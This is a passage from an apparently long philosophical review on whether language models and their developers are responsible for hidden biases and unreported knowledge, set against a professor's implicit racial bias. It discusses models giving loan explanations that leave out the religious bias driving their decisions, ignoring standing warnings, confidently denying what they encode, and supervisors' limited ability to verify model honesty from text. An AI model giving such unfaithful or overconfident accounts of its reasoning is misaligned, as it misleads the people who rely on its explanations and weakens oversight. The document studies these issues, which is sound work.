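Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in the text. One or two "router" heads helped select the position to report, and a group of 32 "gate" heads influenced whether the model reported any position at all. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal state, the model tended to answer "none", even though the router heads still carried the location. A model can therefore have the information it needs for a correct report and still report that nothing happened.

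Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can itself be a form of introspection. They count it as introspective access if the report depends on an internal change, through an internal route, and does more than translate that change directly into words. Much of their disagreement with Singh and colleagues is therefore about how strictly to define "introspection". For P's students, the content of the report matters more than whether it meets the stricter standard. A vague sense that something was odd would help them only if it led P to check the right thing.

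### What a probe finds in an untrained network

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's reports with what a probe could detect in the same internal states. The researchers gave OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences, disturbed its internal states during one of them, and then asked it which one. Early in its training, a probe could identify the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered correctly 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. By the end of this training, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

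So the information was there long before the model could report it. But a probe still found the right sentence 37% of the time in the network before any training, when its weights were random numbers. Such a network has no knowledge in any ordinary sense. The probe can succeed because the disturbance leaves a trace that spreads through the later computations. In general, then, a successful probe does not show that the model has learned anything about what the probe detects.

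It also makes the model's 89.6% weaker evidence of self-knowledge. The trace was easy to find, and the model's accuracy fell to 37.7% when the researchers made the disturbance a few layers later. A bias that works through many small associations might leave no such obvious trace.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that models can have privileged access to their internal states in certain tasks and under favourable conditions, but that this access is neither universal nor reliable.

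Models' control over those states seems at least as limited. Lindsey found that models represented a word such as "aquariums" more strongly when he told them to think about it while writing an unrelated sentence. Aoki and colleagues gave four open models a harder task. Each had to write the same sentence 50 times and received a score after each attempt. The score came from a probe of the model's internal states, but the models were not told what it measured, and they did not reliably raise it. P is in a similar position if she tries to get rid of an association she cannot feel, although if she took an IAT every month, she would at least know what her score was about.

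### Could Claude have predicted its own bias?

None of these introspection experiments tested a bias like the one in Claude's loan decisions. A direct test could use the design that Hahn and colleagues used with their students. Researchers would ask Claude how much more often it would approve applicants from a minority religion, then repeat the question for gender, formal writing and other attributes. They would compare its predictions with audit results and with another model's predictions about Claude.

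If Claude did no better than the other model, it would probably be relying on general knowledge about language models. That knowledge could be extensive, because newer models may have been trained on published audits of older ones. This would be a form of inferential awareness, and it could be enough for Claude to tell a bank what to check. To find out whether Claude could also detect a bias through introspection, researchers would have to train a new, randomly chosen bias into it, as Plunkett and colleagues did with Macbeth's preferences in condos, so that its earlier training data would not help it guess.

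## Philosophical arguments: can an AI system be responsible at all?

Both sides of the debate about Professor P accept that she is a moral agent but disagree about whether she has an excuse. A language model may be no more a moral agent than a thermometer is, in which case it needs no excuse. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, describes it as almost a foregone conclusion that robots cannot be morally responsible, because they lack features such as consciousness, intentionality or empathy and because holding them accountable seems to make no sense. If that is right, premise 7 of the argument by analogy fails for the model, and only the developer is answerable. Some philosophers reject this conclusion, at least for some kinds of responsibility.

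### A taxi that does not care

*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) describes a taxi driver, Travis, who cares only about profit. He finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Stopping would delay him and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal and information, also runs him over. We would call Travis ruthless, and Altehenger and colleagues argue that we could say something similar of Tesber without metaphor.

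They rely on a theory by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, on which caring about something means desiring it for its own sake:

1. An agent is blameworthy for an act if the act is explained by her lack of a desire for something right or good.
2. Some AI systems can have desires.
3. Tesber's only desire on the road is for profit, so it has no desire to avoid killing people.
4. This lack explains why it ran the man over.
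5. So Tesber is blameworthy.

By "blameworthy", they mean only attributability, and they do not claim that Tesber deserves punishment.

For premise 2, they go through the main theories of desire. On the simplest theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about, and Tesber has such a disposition. Arpaly and Schroeder themselves hold that a desire is part of a learning system, which reinforces whatever led to the desired result. Tesber might have desires in this sense if it learns this way from its trips. A language model fits this theory less well, because its developer usually supplies rewards only during training, before customers use it. The argument that a language model has desires would therefore have to rest mainly on its dispositions.

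Premise 4 needs a rule about when an absence explains something. Crops can fail because the rain did not come, but not because aliens failed to bring eternal life to Earth, since that was never a serious possibility. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing people, whereas a dog or a toddler could not easily have had one. On this view, oddly, Tesber is open to criticism and the dog is not, partly because of what Tesber's designers could have done. That seems a better reason to criticise the designers, though the argument does allow us to blame them as well.

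Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that robots are like manipulated people, because engineers chose their goals. Altehenger and colleagues reply that Travis is ruthless however he became so, even if his history would make it unfair to punish him. This is a good reply if the question is attributability, but it leaves open whether a machine could deserve sanctions.

The argument is harder to apply to bias. P wants to mark fairly, so a critic would have to say that she doesn't want it enough, since a stronger desire might have led her to check her marks. To apply the argument to a model that decides on loans, we would first have to find out whether the model wants anything and, if so, what.

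### Asking the machine for its reasons

Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, discusses a further kind of responsibility, answerability. An agent is answerable for an act if she could in principle give her reasons for doing it rather than something else. Tigard thinks only beings like us are fully answerable, but proposes that we design some devices to recognise and respond to people's demands for answers. Someone who has lost a loan or a job wants to know why, and she may be dealing with the device rather than the people who built it.

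In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) assumes that only humans can be responsible agents. Tigard explains that, on this view, humans should give the reasons on the machine's behalf.

In 2021, asking an AI system for its reasons was mostly hopeless. Current language models answer such questions fluently, so in one sense they have the ability Tigard wanted. But when Claude rejected a loan application in the audit by Arcuschin and colleagues, it cited the applicant's debt and not his religion, although religion affected its decisions overall. An applicant who received that explanation might be satisfied and still not know why he was turned down.

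Kropf (2026), in *Should Care Robots Answer?*, sets a higher standard, requiring a good explanation to be sincere and to appeal to moral standards that other people could accept. Kropf concludes that we can treat care robots as answerable, though not accountable in the human sense, and that current robots can meet the sincerity requirement only minimally. P's case suggests that sincerity would not be enough. She could sincerely explain a low mark by pointing to a weak argument, and her student would still not learn that his name had affected the mark.

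### Blaming a machine for other people's benefit

We might have reason to blame AI systems even if they are not blameworthy. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) examine what purposes blame serves for us and how far blaming a machine could still serve them.

Retribution would not justify blaming a machine, because blame is unlikely to hurt it. Blame could change a machine's behaviour only if the machine could learn from it. But blame also lets people protest, show what they value and start conversations about right and wrong, even if its target doesn't understand. For example, people still condemn American slaveholders who died long ago. Similarly, if a self-driving car prioritises speed over pedestrians' safety, condemning the car can show that pedestrians matter.

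Altehenger and Menges conclude that we have a reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it. They add that the usual objection to blaming the innocent, that it unfairly harms them, has little force if blame does not harm the machine.

This argument is about when to express blame, so it does not show that a machine is responsible in any of the senses discussed here. A simpler proposal is to blame the company. That would express the same values, and the company can fix the car. Altehenger and Menges agree that blaming the machine could let the real culprit off too easily, but point out that the culprit may not be there when a victim needs support. If a robot waiter served white customers first, for example, it seems reasonable for a bystander to want to object on the spot, but she could object to what the robot was doing without blaming the robot.

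### Four abilities that a biased agent needs

Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024), in *The Technology of Outrage*, argue that AI systems cannot be biased in the way that makes a person culpable. Such bias requires the abilities to:

- represent the alternatives explicitly
- work out which of them fit one's norms
- use this reasoning to choose between them
- intentionally carry out the choice.

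They say none of the AI systems people had accused of bias could do all this. For example, a program that only turns an application into a score never considers an alternative.

This objection is weaker against the agentic models of late 2026, which can use software tools as well as write text. Such a model can list its options, compare them with a bank's lending rules, choose one and enter the decision in the bank's system. Bridewell and colleagues themselves suggest that a system could have the first three abilities if one part ranked the options and another checked them against explicit norms. The fourth ability is harder to assess because it is unclear what it would take for a model to act intentionally.

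Bridewell and colleagues also cannot easily use these four abilities to blame P while excusing every model. P has all four, but she did not use them to decide that Black students should get lower marks. If a bias is culpable only when it operates through this kind of reasoning, P is not culpable either. If it is enough that the agent has the abilities and could have used them to check for bias, P may be culpable, but an agentic model comes much closer to meeting that condition.

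They also describe a difference between people and models that better reasoning would not remove. A person who makes an unfair decision may feel guilty about it, and the prospect of guilt can make her take more care. They think it is dehumanising to hand such decisions to a machine without a conscience. A model's written apology is poor evidence that it feels anything. If deserving blame requires the capacity for guilt, the progress of agentic models does not show that they meet this requirement.

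### Acting on a purpose of one's own

In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) argues that AI systems are not moral agents on either of two views of agency. On the "mechanistic" view, an agent represents the world, has goals and acts to achieve them. Many AI systems fit this description, but moral responsibility has three further conditions, which Dai takes from Christian List and Philip Pettit: the agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options and have control over which one it takes.

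Dai doubts that AI systems have enough control to be responsible, because a model that writes "action A is better than action B" has not done A. This objection was fair for the research Dai was criticising, in which models answered questions about imaginary dilemmas, but it doesn't apply to a model that can approve a loan itself.

Dai's other doubts about control are more convincing. A model that chooses one piece of text at a time may control each choice but not the overall pattern. If it assesses every loan application separately, it cannot detect that it approves applicants from one religious group more often. Someone could give it the records and ask it to check, but P can decide to check her marks without being asked. Dai also questions what it would mean to hold a model responsible. We could retrain it, but that looks more like repairing a product than penalising an agent.

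The second view, which Dai calls "volitional", comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor. On this view, agents have purposes of their own, and they choose partly by asking what kind of person they want to be. A computer calculates a payroll only because people use it for that. If someone ran the same program to calculate pi, the computer would be calculating pi. Dai argues that training a model to follow a written set of principles does not give it a purpose of its own, because people wrote the principles.

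Making a system more capable does not answer this objection, because it could still serve only other people's purposes. But P also learned her values from other people, and we still regard them as hers. Taylor's example also does not fit a trained model very well. Claude's tendency to approve more applicants from minority religions did not depend on what a user wanted, so it was not simply the user's purpose. That does not make it Claude's purpose, and it may not have been anyone's.

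Dai recommends treating AI systems as the outcome of political processes and asking whether the people who shaped them made their decisions legitimately. This moves the question of responsibility from the model to people.

### The responsibility gap

It may also be difficult to hold those people responsible. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create what philosophers now call a responsibility gap. Their makers and operators do not know enough about what the machines will do, or control it enough, to be responsible, and the machines cannot be responsible themselves. *Owning Decisions* (2024) explains that knowledge and control matter because it would be unfair to blame or punish someone who lacked them.

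Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises the argument. If we can trace responsibility to some person, there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target either, then it was a mistake to demand that somebody be responsible, so nothing is missing. This may be right about blame, but it does not settle who should repair the harm. An applicant wrongly refused a loan needs a new decision even if nobody deserves blame for the refusal.

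For hidden biases, the responsibility gap may also be smaller than Matthias feared. A developer cannot predict every decision its model will make, but it can test the model on thousands of paired applications. By Washington and Kelly's reasoning, a company whose job is to build such models could not excuse itself by saying it had never looked for bias. It would have a better excuse for a bias that no available test could find.

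Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, similarly think that designers or deployers are, for now, generally responsible for what AI systems believe, because current systems lack the right kind of agency. They count a system's predictions as beliefs, or at least as "belief-like states". One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. It gave a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours a risk score of 8, and a white man who had committed two armed robberies and attempted a third a score of 3.

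They expect this may change, and that AI systems could even become more responsible for their beliefs than people are. People often excuse a bad belief by saying that they cannot choose what to believe, or that they have limited memory and time to think. An AI system might have less claim to either excuse, since it can process more information and might be able to delete what it has stored.

The experiments on language models suggest that this is still some way off. An agentic model can delete a note it saved in a file, but it normally cannot remove an association it learned in training. Calderon and colleagues also found that strong models often failed to recall facts they had encoded. For now, limited memory and control could excuse such a model at least as plausibly as they could excuse P.

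### What developers ask their models to say

Developers have published standards for how their models should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that the model should acknowledge uncertainty where relevant and express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also says that Claude should not lie about its reasoning, and that the reasoning it writes before an answer should reflect what drives its behaviour. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that models should express uncertainty when this should affect what the user does, and should not mislead users by deliberately withholding important information.

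Claude's loan explanations would fare differently under these standards. If Claude did not know that religion was affecting its decisions, it did not deliberately withhold anything. But its written reasoning still did not reflect what drove the decisions, so it fell short of what Anthropic asks for.

It can also be unclear how much confidence a model has. On the Volvo question, Gemma's answer probabilities strongly favoured "BMW", while the probe gave that answer a very low score. If a rule required Gemma to express the confidence it has, we still wouldn't know which of the two measures to use.

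A published standard does not make a model responsible for meeting it, any more than a marking policy makes the marking software responsible for the marks. But the public can see from the standard what the developer is aiming for, and can reasonably ask whether the developer has checked that the model meets it.

### What a supervisor can learn from text

Checking a model may be hard for anyone who sees only what it writes. Mason and Anand (2026) try to prove this mathematically in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*. They call a model honest if it answers correctly when a question has an answer and declines when it has none. This definition does not cover what the model encodes or why it made a decision.

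Suppose that someone asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. If the study exists, an honest model should report its conclusion. If it does not, the model should decline to answer. Let ε be the error rate we are willing to accept. The model sees the same words in both cases, so it has a single set of probabilities for its responses, and these would have to satisfy:

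P(correct answer) ≥ 1 − ε and P(declining) ≥ 1 − ε

With an error rate of 10%, each probability would have to be at least 0.9. Their sum would then be at least 1.8, but it cannot exceed 1. So no model can meet the standard in both cases unless ε is at least 0.5.

The mathematics is correct, but the result is less worrying than it sounds. If Dr Yamamoto had published the study, it might have been in the training data, and training would then have produced a different model. The theorem shows that one fixed model cannot be right in both situations, but it does not settle whether training could produce a model that is right in ours.

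The second theorem concerns learning and covers models that can look things up. A supervisor rewards the model's answers but has limited resources for checking each one. If checking a made-up answer would take more than the supervisor has, the supervisor can't tell whether it is true and has to give the same reward either way. The model therefore can't learn from that reward when to give the answer and when to decline. Adding more supervisors does not help if each one sees only the previous one's verdict.

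Mason and Anand limit this result to checks on a model already in use, because people who prepare training data can spend much longer on each answer. They do not claim that developers cannot train a model to be honest by looking only at its text. The proof also leaves out what a model might learn from other questions. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions, the training carried over well to new questions of the same kind, but poorly to questions where the errors came from strong associations. So training a model on answers that people can check may teach it something about answers they cannot check, but not reliably.

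Mason and Anand also tested four small models on 200 questions, half of which had no answer. The models tended to report more confidence in made-up answers than in correct ones (an AUC of 0.28 to 0.36, where 0.5 is chance). Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next words, was a better warning sign, with an AUC of 0.76.

They then simulated a supervisor who could check 30% of the answers and replace any fabrications with a refusal. Without checks, the models were right 75.8% of the time. This rose to 87.6% when the supervisor used length to choose which answers to check, and to 90.2% when it used entropy. Information from inside the model therefore helped, but only a little more than answer length did. Entropy also failed on citations, because the models invented references with more confidence than they reported real ones.

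Mason and Anand conclude that responsibility for a model's honesty lies solely with its owner, since users who see only text cannot verify it. This is partly right about forward-looking responsibility. Only the owner can examine the internal states of a model like Claude, so the owner must have the duty to do so. But users can check more than the supervisor in Mason and Anand's theorems, who judges one answer at a time. Users can compare many decisions, as the audit of Claude did. An employer that has been warned about hidden bias and never runs such a test could not put all the responsibility on the developer.

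## What each position implies for a model that does not report what it encodes

We can now apply the arguments about Professor P to language models. Three cases cover most of what the experiments found:

- **The lost author.** Someone asks a model who wrote *Romola*, and it answers "Charles Dickens". A probe ranks George Eliot first, but the model never gives that answer in 1,000 attempts.
- **The loan.** A model rejects a loan application, and its explanation mentions only the applicant's debt. It would have approved the same application from a member of another religion, and an audit of thousands of applications would show the same tendency.
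- **The ignored warning.** A model gets the *Romola* question, but its instructions say that models like it often fail to recall facts they have stored, and that working through related facts or searching the web helps. It has time to do both. It does neither, and answers "Charles Dickens, without a doubt."

For now, this section assumes that a model can be responsible for what it does. It also assumes that the model's developer could have tested for these problems but did not, and that the developer wrote the warning without checking whether the model would follow it.

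The table extends each philosophical position to these cases. Most of the verdicts are about blameworthiness, but Brownstein's are about attributability and Zheng's are about the duty to repair harm.

| Position | What it requires | Does the model meet this? | Verdict on the model | Verdict on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saul | The agent knows that it is probably biased and does nothing | Only after the warning | To blame for ignoring the warning | To blame if it knows the research and does nothing |
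| Levy | The process behind the fault responds to reasons, or the fault expresses the agent's integrated outlook | Not for the lost author or the loan; possibly for the failure to check | Possibly to blame for not checking | To blame for choosing not to test |
| Sher and Holroyd | The agent should have been aware of the problem | Yes after the warning; doubtful for the lost author; not from a single loan application | To blame for ignoring the warning | To blame for the loan, and probably in the other cases |
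| Washington and Kelly | The agent's role requires it to know, and the knowledge is available | Yes after the warning; for the loan, only if a model can hold a role | To blame for ignoring the warning, and perhaps for the loan | To blame in all three cases |
| Holroyd and Kelly | The agent could control the effect indirectly | Yes after the warning; otherwise only with the right tools | Open to criticism for ignoring the warning | Open to criticism in all three cases |
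| Brownstein | The act reflects something the agent cares about | There is no good evidence of the emotional part | The fault does not reflect on it | Depends on how the company behaves more widely |
| Madva | The agent is at least partly aware | Perhaps slightly for the lost author and the loan; more after the warning | Some blame, mostly for ignoring the warning | Little reduction in blame |
| Zheng | The agent's role or closeness to the harm makes it fair to ask for help | Yes | Should redo the work | Should find the harm and help to repair it |
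| Vargas | Holding such agents responsible makes them respond better to reasons | Mostly not, because criticism rarely outlasts the conversation | Usually not to blame | To blame, because criticism can change what it does |

### The disputed verdicts

The positions agree most about the case of the ignored warning, in which the model has the relevant information and a way to act on it. Several of the other verdicts are disputable.

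Saul's position depends on what it takes for a model to know that it is probably biased. A recent model may have learned from published audits that models like it are biased, but it may not use this finding when it assesses a loan, just as it does not use what it encodes about George Eliot. Saul blames people for not acting on what they know, and it would be odd to blame a model for not acting on information it cannot retrieve. The warning is different because, if the model can answer questions about it, the model has the information in a form it can use.

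For Levy, whether the model is responsible depends mainly on whether its failure to check came from a process that responds to reasons. The developer could test this. Suppose the model checks 5% of its answers without the warning, 60% with it, and 95% when the question is about a drug dose. It then responds to reasons for checking, although it missed one this time, and Levy could hold it responsible. If it checks 5% of its answers whatever it is told, he would have to excuse it. A model that ignores every warning therefore has a better excuse than one that ignores a few. This result is less strange given that a developer has less excuse for relying on warnings when the model ignores them all.

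Sher's and Holroyd's positions depend on what the model should have noticed. A model that sees one loan application at a time cannot notice a pattern across applications, but researchers have tried asking models about their own output. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) first measured a model's implicit bias with a task based on the IAT, then asked the model to reflect on its answers. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes models that pass explicit tests of bias but still pair words in racist and sexist ways. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it could be wrong, it recognised the bias. So a model may be able to gain observational awareness from its own output, but somebody has to prompt it or set up a procedure for prompting it.

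Washington and Kelly would blame a human loan officer who had never looked into hidden bias, because it was her job to know about it. But the student in their example enrolled in the course and the doctor chose to practise medicine, whereas a bank puts the model in the loan officer's place. They hold the doctor responsible both for failing to keep up with medicine and for each patient she harms as a result. The model has no comparable earlier failure, because the developer decided what it would learn and when its training would end. It seems more reasonable to say that whoever gives a model this role takes on the duty to know about its biases.

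On Washington and Kelly's view, a developer's blame also depends on when it released the model. Much of the research on hidden knowledge and unverbalized bias appeared between 2024 and 2026, so a company that released a loan model in 2022 has a better excuse than one that releases it now. Washington and Kelly adopt Miranda Fricker's idea of "moral–epistemic disappointment", a milder reaction than blame, for people who are slow to pick up a new moral insight during such periods of change.

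But the general danger was known before 2022. Johnson mentions a program that St George's Hospital Medical School used to screen applicants. Its developers had carefully studied how staff chose applicants, and in 1988 an inquiry found that the program unfairly rejected women and people with non-European-sounding names. Any company that has automated decisions about people since then has had a reason to test for bias, even if it could not have known how bias might be hidden in a language model.

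Holroyd and Kelly's verdict on the loan depends on which tools the model has. A model cannot hide an applicant's religion from itself after reading the application, but an agentic model could use another program to remove such details first. It could also reason for longer, but *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this reduces only some implicit biases. After the warning, the model needs less foresight, because it would only have to pause before answering and run a search. This would be an example of what the philosopher Nancy Snow calls intervention control, which Holroyd and colleagues describe as a person halting or redirecting an automatic process.

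Brownstein's emotional requirement is hard to apply to both models and companies. If a model favoured the same religion in loans, hiring and university admissions, it would show the pattern of behaviour we expect from caring, but we would have no good evidence that it felt the emotion. We readily say that a company doesn't care about fairness if it tests every model for speed and never for bias, although a company has no emotions apart from those of its staff. Anyone who drops the requirement for companies needs a reason to keep it for models. One possible reason is that a company consists of people who do care about things.

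Vargas's view supports blaming developers, provided that people do blame them. In eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did (*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*). If this holds for loans, a bank could reduce public pressure on itself by replacing a biased loan officer with an equally biased model. Vargas would then have a reason to want people to be angrier about algorithms, or at least about the companies behind them.

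### Do human and algorithmic biases share a structure?

Premise 7 of the argument by analogy is that no other difference between P and a model, or between P and the model's developer, matters to responsibility. Johnson gives perhaps the best support for part of this premise by arguing that human and algorithmic biases share a structure. Both people and programs can have what Johnson calls "truly implicit" biases, which work without any stored stereotype. The program that predicts who is good with computers is an example.

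This shared structure leads to a shared difficulty, which Johnson calls the Proxy Problem. Suppose a bank deletes every applicant's race from its records. Neighbourhoods are often racially segregated, so a program that looks for patterns in past loans can use postcodes instead and make much the same decisions. People can also rely on proxies. One of Johnson's characters never considers his colleague Jan's age, but assumes she is bad with computers because she trusts Fox News. Since the channel's viewers tend to be older, he will often make this assumption about older people without holding any belief about them as a group.

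Removing the proxies can make decisions less accurate. A philosophy department that hides the names of job applicants might rely on their publications instead. But women make up about a quarter of philosophy faculty and write only about 14–16% of the papers in philosophy journals. If the department ignored publications too, it would lose much of its usual evidence about the candidates. Johnson concludes that algorithmic bias has no purely algorithmic solution.

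The Proxy Problem also makes the loan bias harder to control. The developer or the bank could delete the sentence about the applicant's religion, but the applicant's name, address and school might still reveal that religion. They would need to run the audit again to find out whether the deletion had worked.

Johnson (2024) develops the comparison into a general theory in *Varieties of Bias*. In one example, Mary applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics. Mr. T rejects her because he believes that women are naturally worse at abstract thinking. Ms. O, who says she believes in equality, finds Mary less suitable but cannot say why. MatGPT, a program trained on records of which past students succeeded, also rejects her. All three guess Mary's ability from limited evidence, and her gender affects the guess.

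For Johnson, a bias is anything that favours one conclusion when the evidence leaves several open. Biases in this sense can be useful. For example, our visual system processes images as if light came from above, which it usually does, and this helps us see depth.

In the lost author case, the model may have answered "Dickens" because he is one of the most famous of the many writers who could have written a Victorian novel. If so, the answer is a biased guess in Johnson's neutral sense, although the stored fact about Eliot is not a bias. That would make the case more like P's than it first seemed, because in both a strong association overrides something better.

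Thomas Kelly defends a rival theory that a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm. His *In Defense of Bias* (2025) replies to Johnson that many typical biases are not best understood as responses to evidence that leaves several conclusions open. P's marking might be an example, since the two essays were equally good and the evidence for this was on the page in front of her. But Kelly's theory can also count both Ms. O and MatGPT as biased, because both depart from the norm of judging applicants on their merits. The two philosophers agree that programs can have these biases but disagree about what the biases have in common.

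Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, objects that Johnson considers only biased data and overlooks bias in algorithms themselves. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and were slow to hire enough teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. The problem was the decision to allocate something scarce in alphabetical order, not any error in the list of names.

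Stinson also distinguishes where a bias is located from who is responsible for it. If researchers find that religion affects a loan decision through a model's internal states, they have located the bias, but they have not shown whether the model, the developer or the bank is responsible for it.

Johnson is similarly cautious, and allows that theories of moral responsibility might give us reason to treat human and machine biases as entirely distinct. The comparison might also fail if human biases essentially involve emotion and machines cannot have emotions. In the later article, Johnson adds that a program and a judge might both rate someone as likely to reoffend without reasoning in the same way. The shared structure is a good reason to use similar methods to look for bias in people and models, but it does not establish premise 7.

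### A missing fact is not a prejudice

The case of the lost author may seem unrelated to implicit bias. P's association involves an evaluation of people and may show something about how she regards them, whereas the lost author case involves only the fact that George Eliot wrote *Romola*.

The best reply is that we also hold people responsible for failing to use neutral facts. A doctor who reads about a patient's allergy but forgets it when she writes a prescription is to blame if she should have checked the file, even though nothing was wrong with the information in her memory. Sher's example of Julian, who steered a ferry onto rocks marked on the chart, is similar.

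This works for blame and for the duty to repair harm, but less well for attributability. If a friend forgets your birthday, you may be hurt because it suggests that you don't matter much to her. A model's failure to name George Eliot doesn't suggest anything similar about its attitude to her or to the person who asked. The loan case doesn't have this problem, because the model treats people differently according to their religion, much as P treats her students differently according to their race.

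### Leaving something out

Another difference is that P does something to her students, whereas the model only fails to report information. We often judge omissions less harshly than acts.

However, all three models omit what they encode as part of a misleading statement. Two output that Dickens wrote *Romola*, and the third rejects an application and gives debt as the reason. A model that encoded "George Eliot" but answered only "I don't know" would be a purer case of omission. It would usually do much less harm, because the person asking could look elsewhere.

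An omission is also more serious if other people rely on the agent to speak. A surveyor who sees a crack in a wall and leaves it out of her report cannot defend herself by saying that everything she wrote was true. The bank reads the model's explanations partly to check that its decisions are fair, and an explanation that leaves out the effect of religion fails at that purpose. But the surveyor saw the crack, while the model may not have had usable information about the effect of religion, so the reply shows that the omission matters without showing that the model is to blame for it.

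### Correcting errors without finding them

A more serious difference is that once P learns of the bias, P can hide the names on every essay without knowing which marks were unfair, whereas learning that it has hidden knowledge does not give a model any of the missing answers.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 hard questions, gets 790 wrong, and encodes the right answer to 90 of those. Even if the developer gave it both numbers, they would not identify the 90 questions, and the model would still wrongly name Dickens as the author of *Romola*.

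The model could respond to this problem as P does, with procedures that don't require finding the errors first. It could work through related facts or search the web before answering any hard question. It could also say that it was unsure, which would be appropriate for most of the 1,000 questions. The model could use either procedure in the case of the ignored warning without needing a probe.

But expressing doubt would be equally appropriate for the other 700 wrong answers, where the model encodes nothing useful. If it confidently names Dickens when it is usually wrong about such questions, we can criticise its confidence whether or not it has stored anything about Eliot. The stored knowledge strengthens this criticism only if the model could have retrieved it without outside help, for example by listing Eliot's novels. If no amount of reasoning would have produced "George Eliot", only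 the researchers could have used the stored fact.

The comparison with P is therefore much weaker in the lost author case than in the loan case. The loan bias affects decisions in one direction, as P's bias does, and hiding the applicants' religion might correct many decisions at once, but no similar single change would supply the facts a model leaves out.

### Who holds the tools, and who remembers to use them

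Developers hold most of the means of detecting and controlling what a model encodes, whereas P can decide to take an IAT this afternoon.

One reply is that P depends on other people too. She relies on a test that others designed, the IAT, and she needs a colleague or an administrator to hide her students' names. But she can choose to take the test and ask for the names to be hidden, whereas a model cannot arrange for its developer to examine it.

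An agentic model can take smaller steps, such as searching, asking a second model to judge an application without the religious details, or telling the bank that its decisions need an audit. If a model can be responsible at all, it could be responsible for not taking such steps when it has good reason to. That duty is much lighter than P's. Washington and Kelly excuse an agent who lacks control over an act, unless the agent is responsible for that lack of control. A model without a search tool is not responsible for lacking one, but the developer or bank that left it out may be.

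Memory is another difference between people and many models. People often gain ecological control over time. P, for example, could practise thinking of a Black scholar whenever she thinks about academic success, or put up pictures of Black scholars in her office. Holroyd and colleagues mention evidence that pictures of people who defy a stereotype can reduce bias. Many models start each conversation without any record of earlier ones, so they cannot build up habits like these.

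However, control does not always require the agent to remember. Someone with severe memory loss can keep a reminder in a notebook to check the stove. A standing instruction can do the same for a model, and some agentic models can save notes. The ignored warning was a standing instruction, so a lack of memory does not excuse the model in that case.

The person with the notebook chooses what to write in it, but for most models, the developer or the customer decides what carries over from one conversation to the next. So the reply shows that lasting control of a model's behaviour is possible, but much of the responsibility for that control belongs to the people who can provide it.

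### Negligence, recklessness and dishonesty

Stinson uses the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between recklessness and negligence. A reckless person knows they are creating an unreasonable risk, whereas a negligent person does not know but should. One of Stinson's examples of negligence is a 2016 paper by Wu and Zhang, who claimed that a program could predict criminality from photographs of faces. They apparently did not foresee any harm, but they could easily have read about the long history of such attempts and how they were discredited.

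Dishonesty also requires intent to mislead, and the lost author case gives no more evidence of that intent than the Volvo answer did. Without a warning, the model's answer looks like an ordinary mistake, or at worst negligence if the model had good reason to doubt its memory for such facts.

There would be evidence of dishonesty if the model filed *Romola* under Eliot whenever it sorted a library but, when a bookseller had instructed it to sell more Dickens, told customers that Dickens wrote it. The model would be using the right answer for one purpose and giving the wrong one for another, and the instruction would supply a motive. None of the three cases includes evidence like this.

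The loan explanation is more suspicious, because the stated reason makes the decision look fairer than it was. But a model can leave out religion because it has no usable information about religion's effect, in which case its explanation is wrong in the same way as P's sincere comments on an essay. To show that the model was lying, researchers would need evidence that it represented religion as its reason and concealed this, which an audit of its decisions and explanations does not provide.

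If the model understood the warning it ignored, it knowingly took a risk, which is closer to recklessness than to negligence. Little is at stake when the question is who wrote a novel, but the same behaviour would be alarming if the question were about the dose of a drug. A reckless answer can still be sincere, and the model may have had no doubt about Dickens.

The verdict on a developer can change quickly. A company that has never looked for religious bias in its loan model is negligent if it should have looked. If it runs an audit, finds the bias and sells the model unchanged, it is reckless. If it then assures banks that religion makes no difference, it is dishonest. The company's dishonesty is easier to prove than a model's, because the company will have emails and test results that show what its staff knew.

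An agent can also make things worse by confidently claiming ignorance or innocence. A model that cannot name the author of *Romola* can truthfully say "I don't know who wrote *Romola*" if knowing means being able to answer. If it says "I have no information about who wrote *Romola*", it is making a claim about what it encodes, which would be false in the case of the lost author. It would also have little basis for that claim, since models sometimes deny having a thought that researchers have just planted. Similarly, P can truthfully say that she has not noticed any bias, but if she says that she is not biased, she is claiming something she has never checked.

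A confident denial can do further harm by discouraging people from checking. A bank that reads "religion played no part in this decision" may see no need for an audit. If the model had reason to know that it could not tell, the denial is negligent, even if the bias was excusable. It is a lie only if the model has usable information that the denial is false. The model could easily make a more careful statement, such as "I can't recall the author, but a search might help" or "I can't tell whether religion affected this."

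### If a model cannot be responsible

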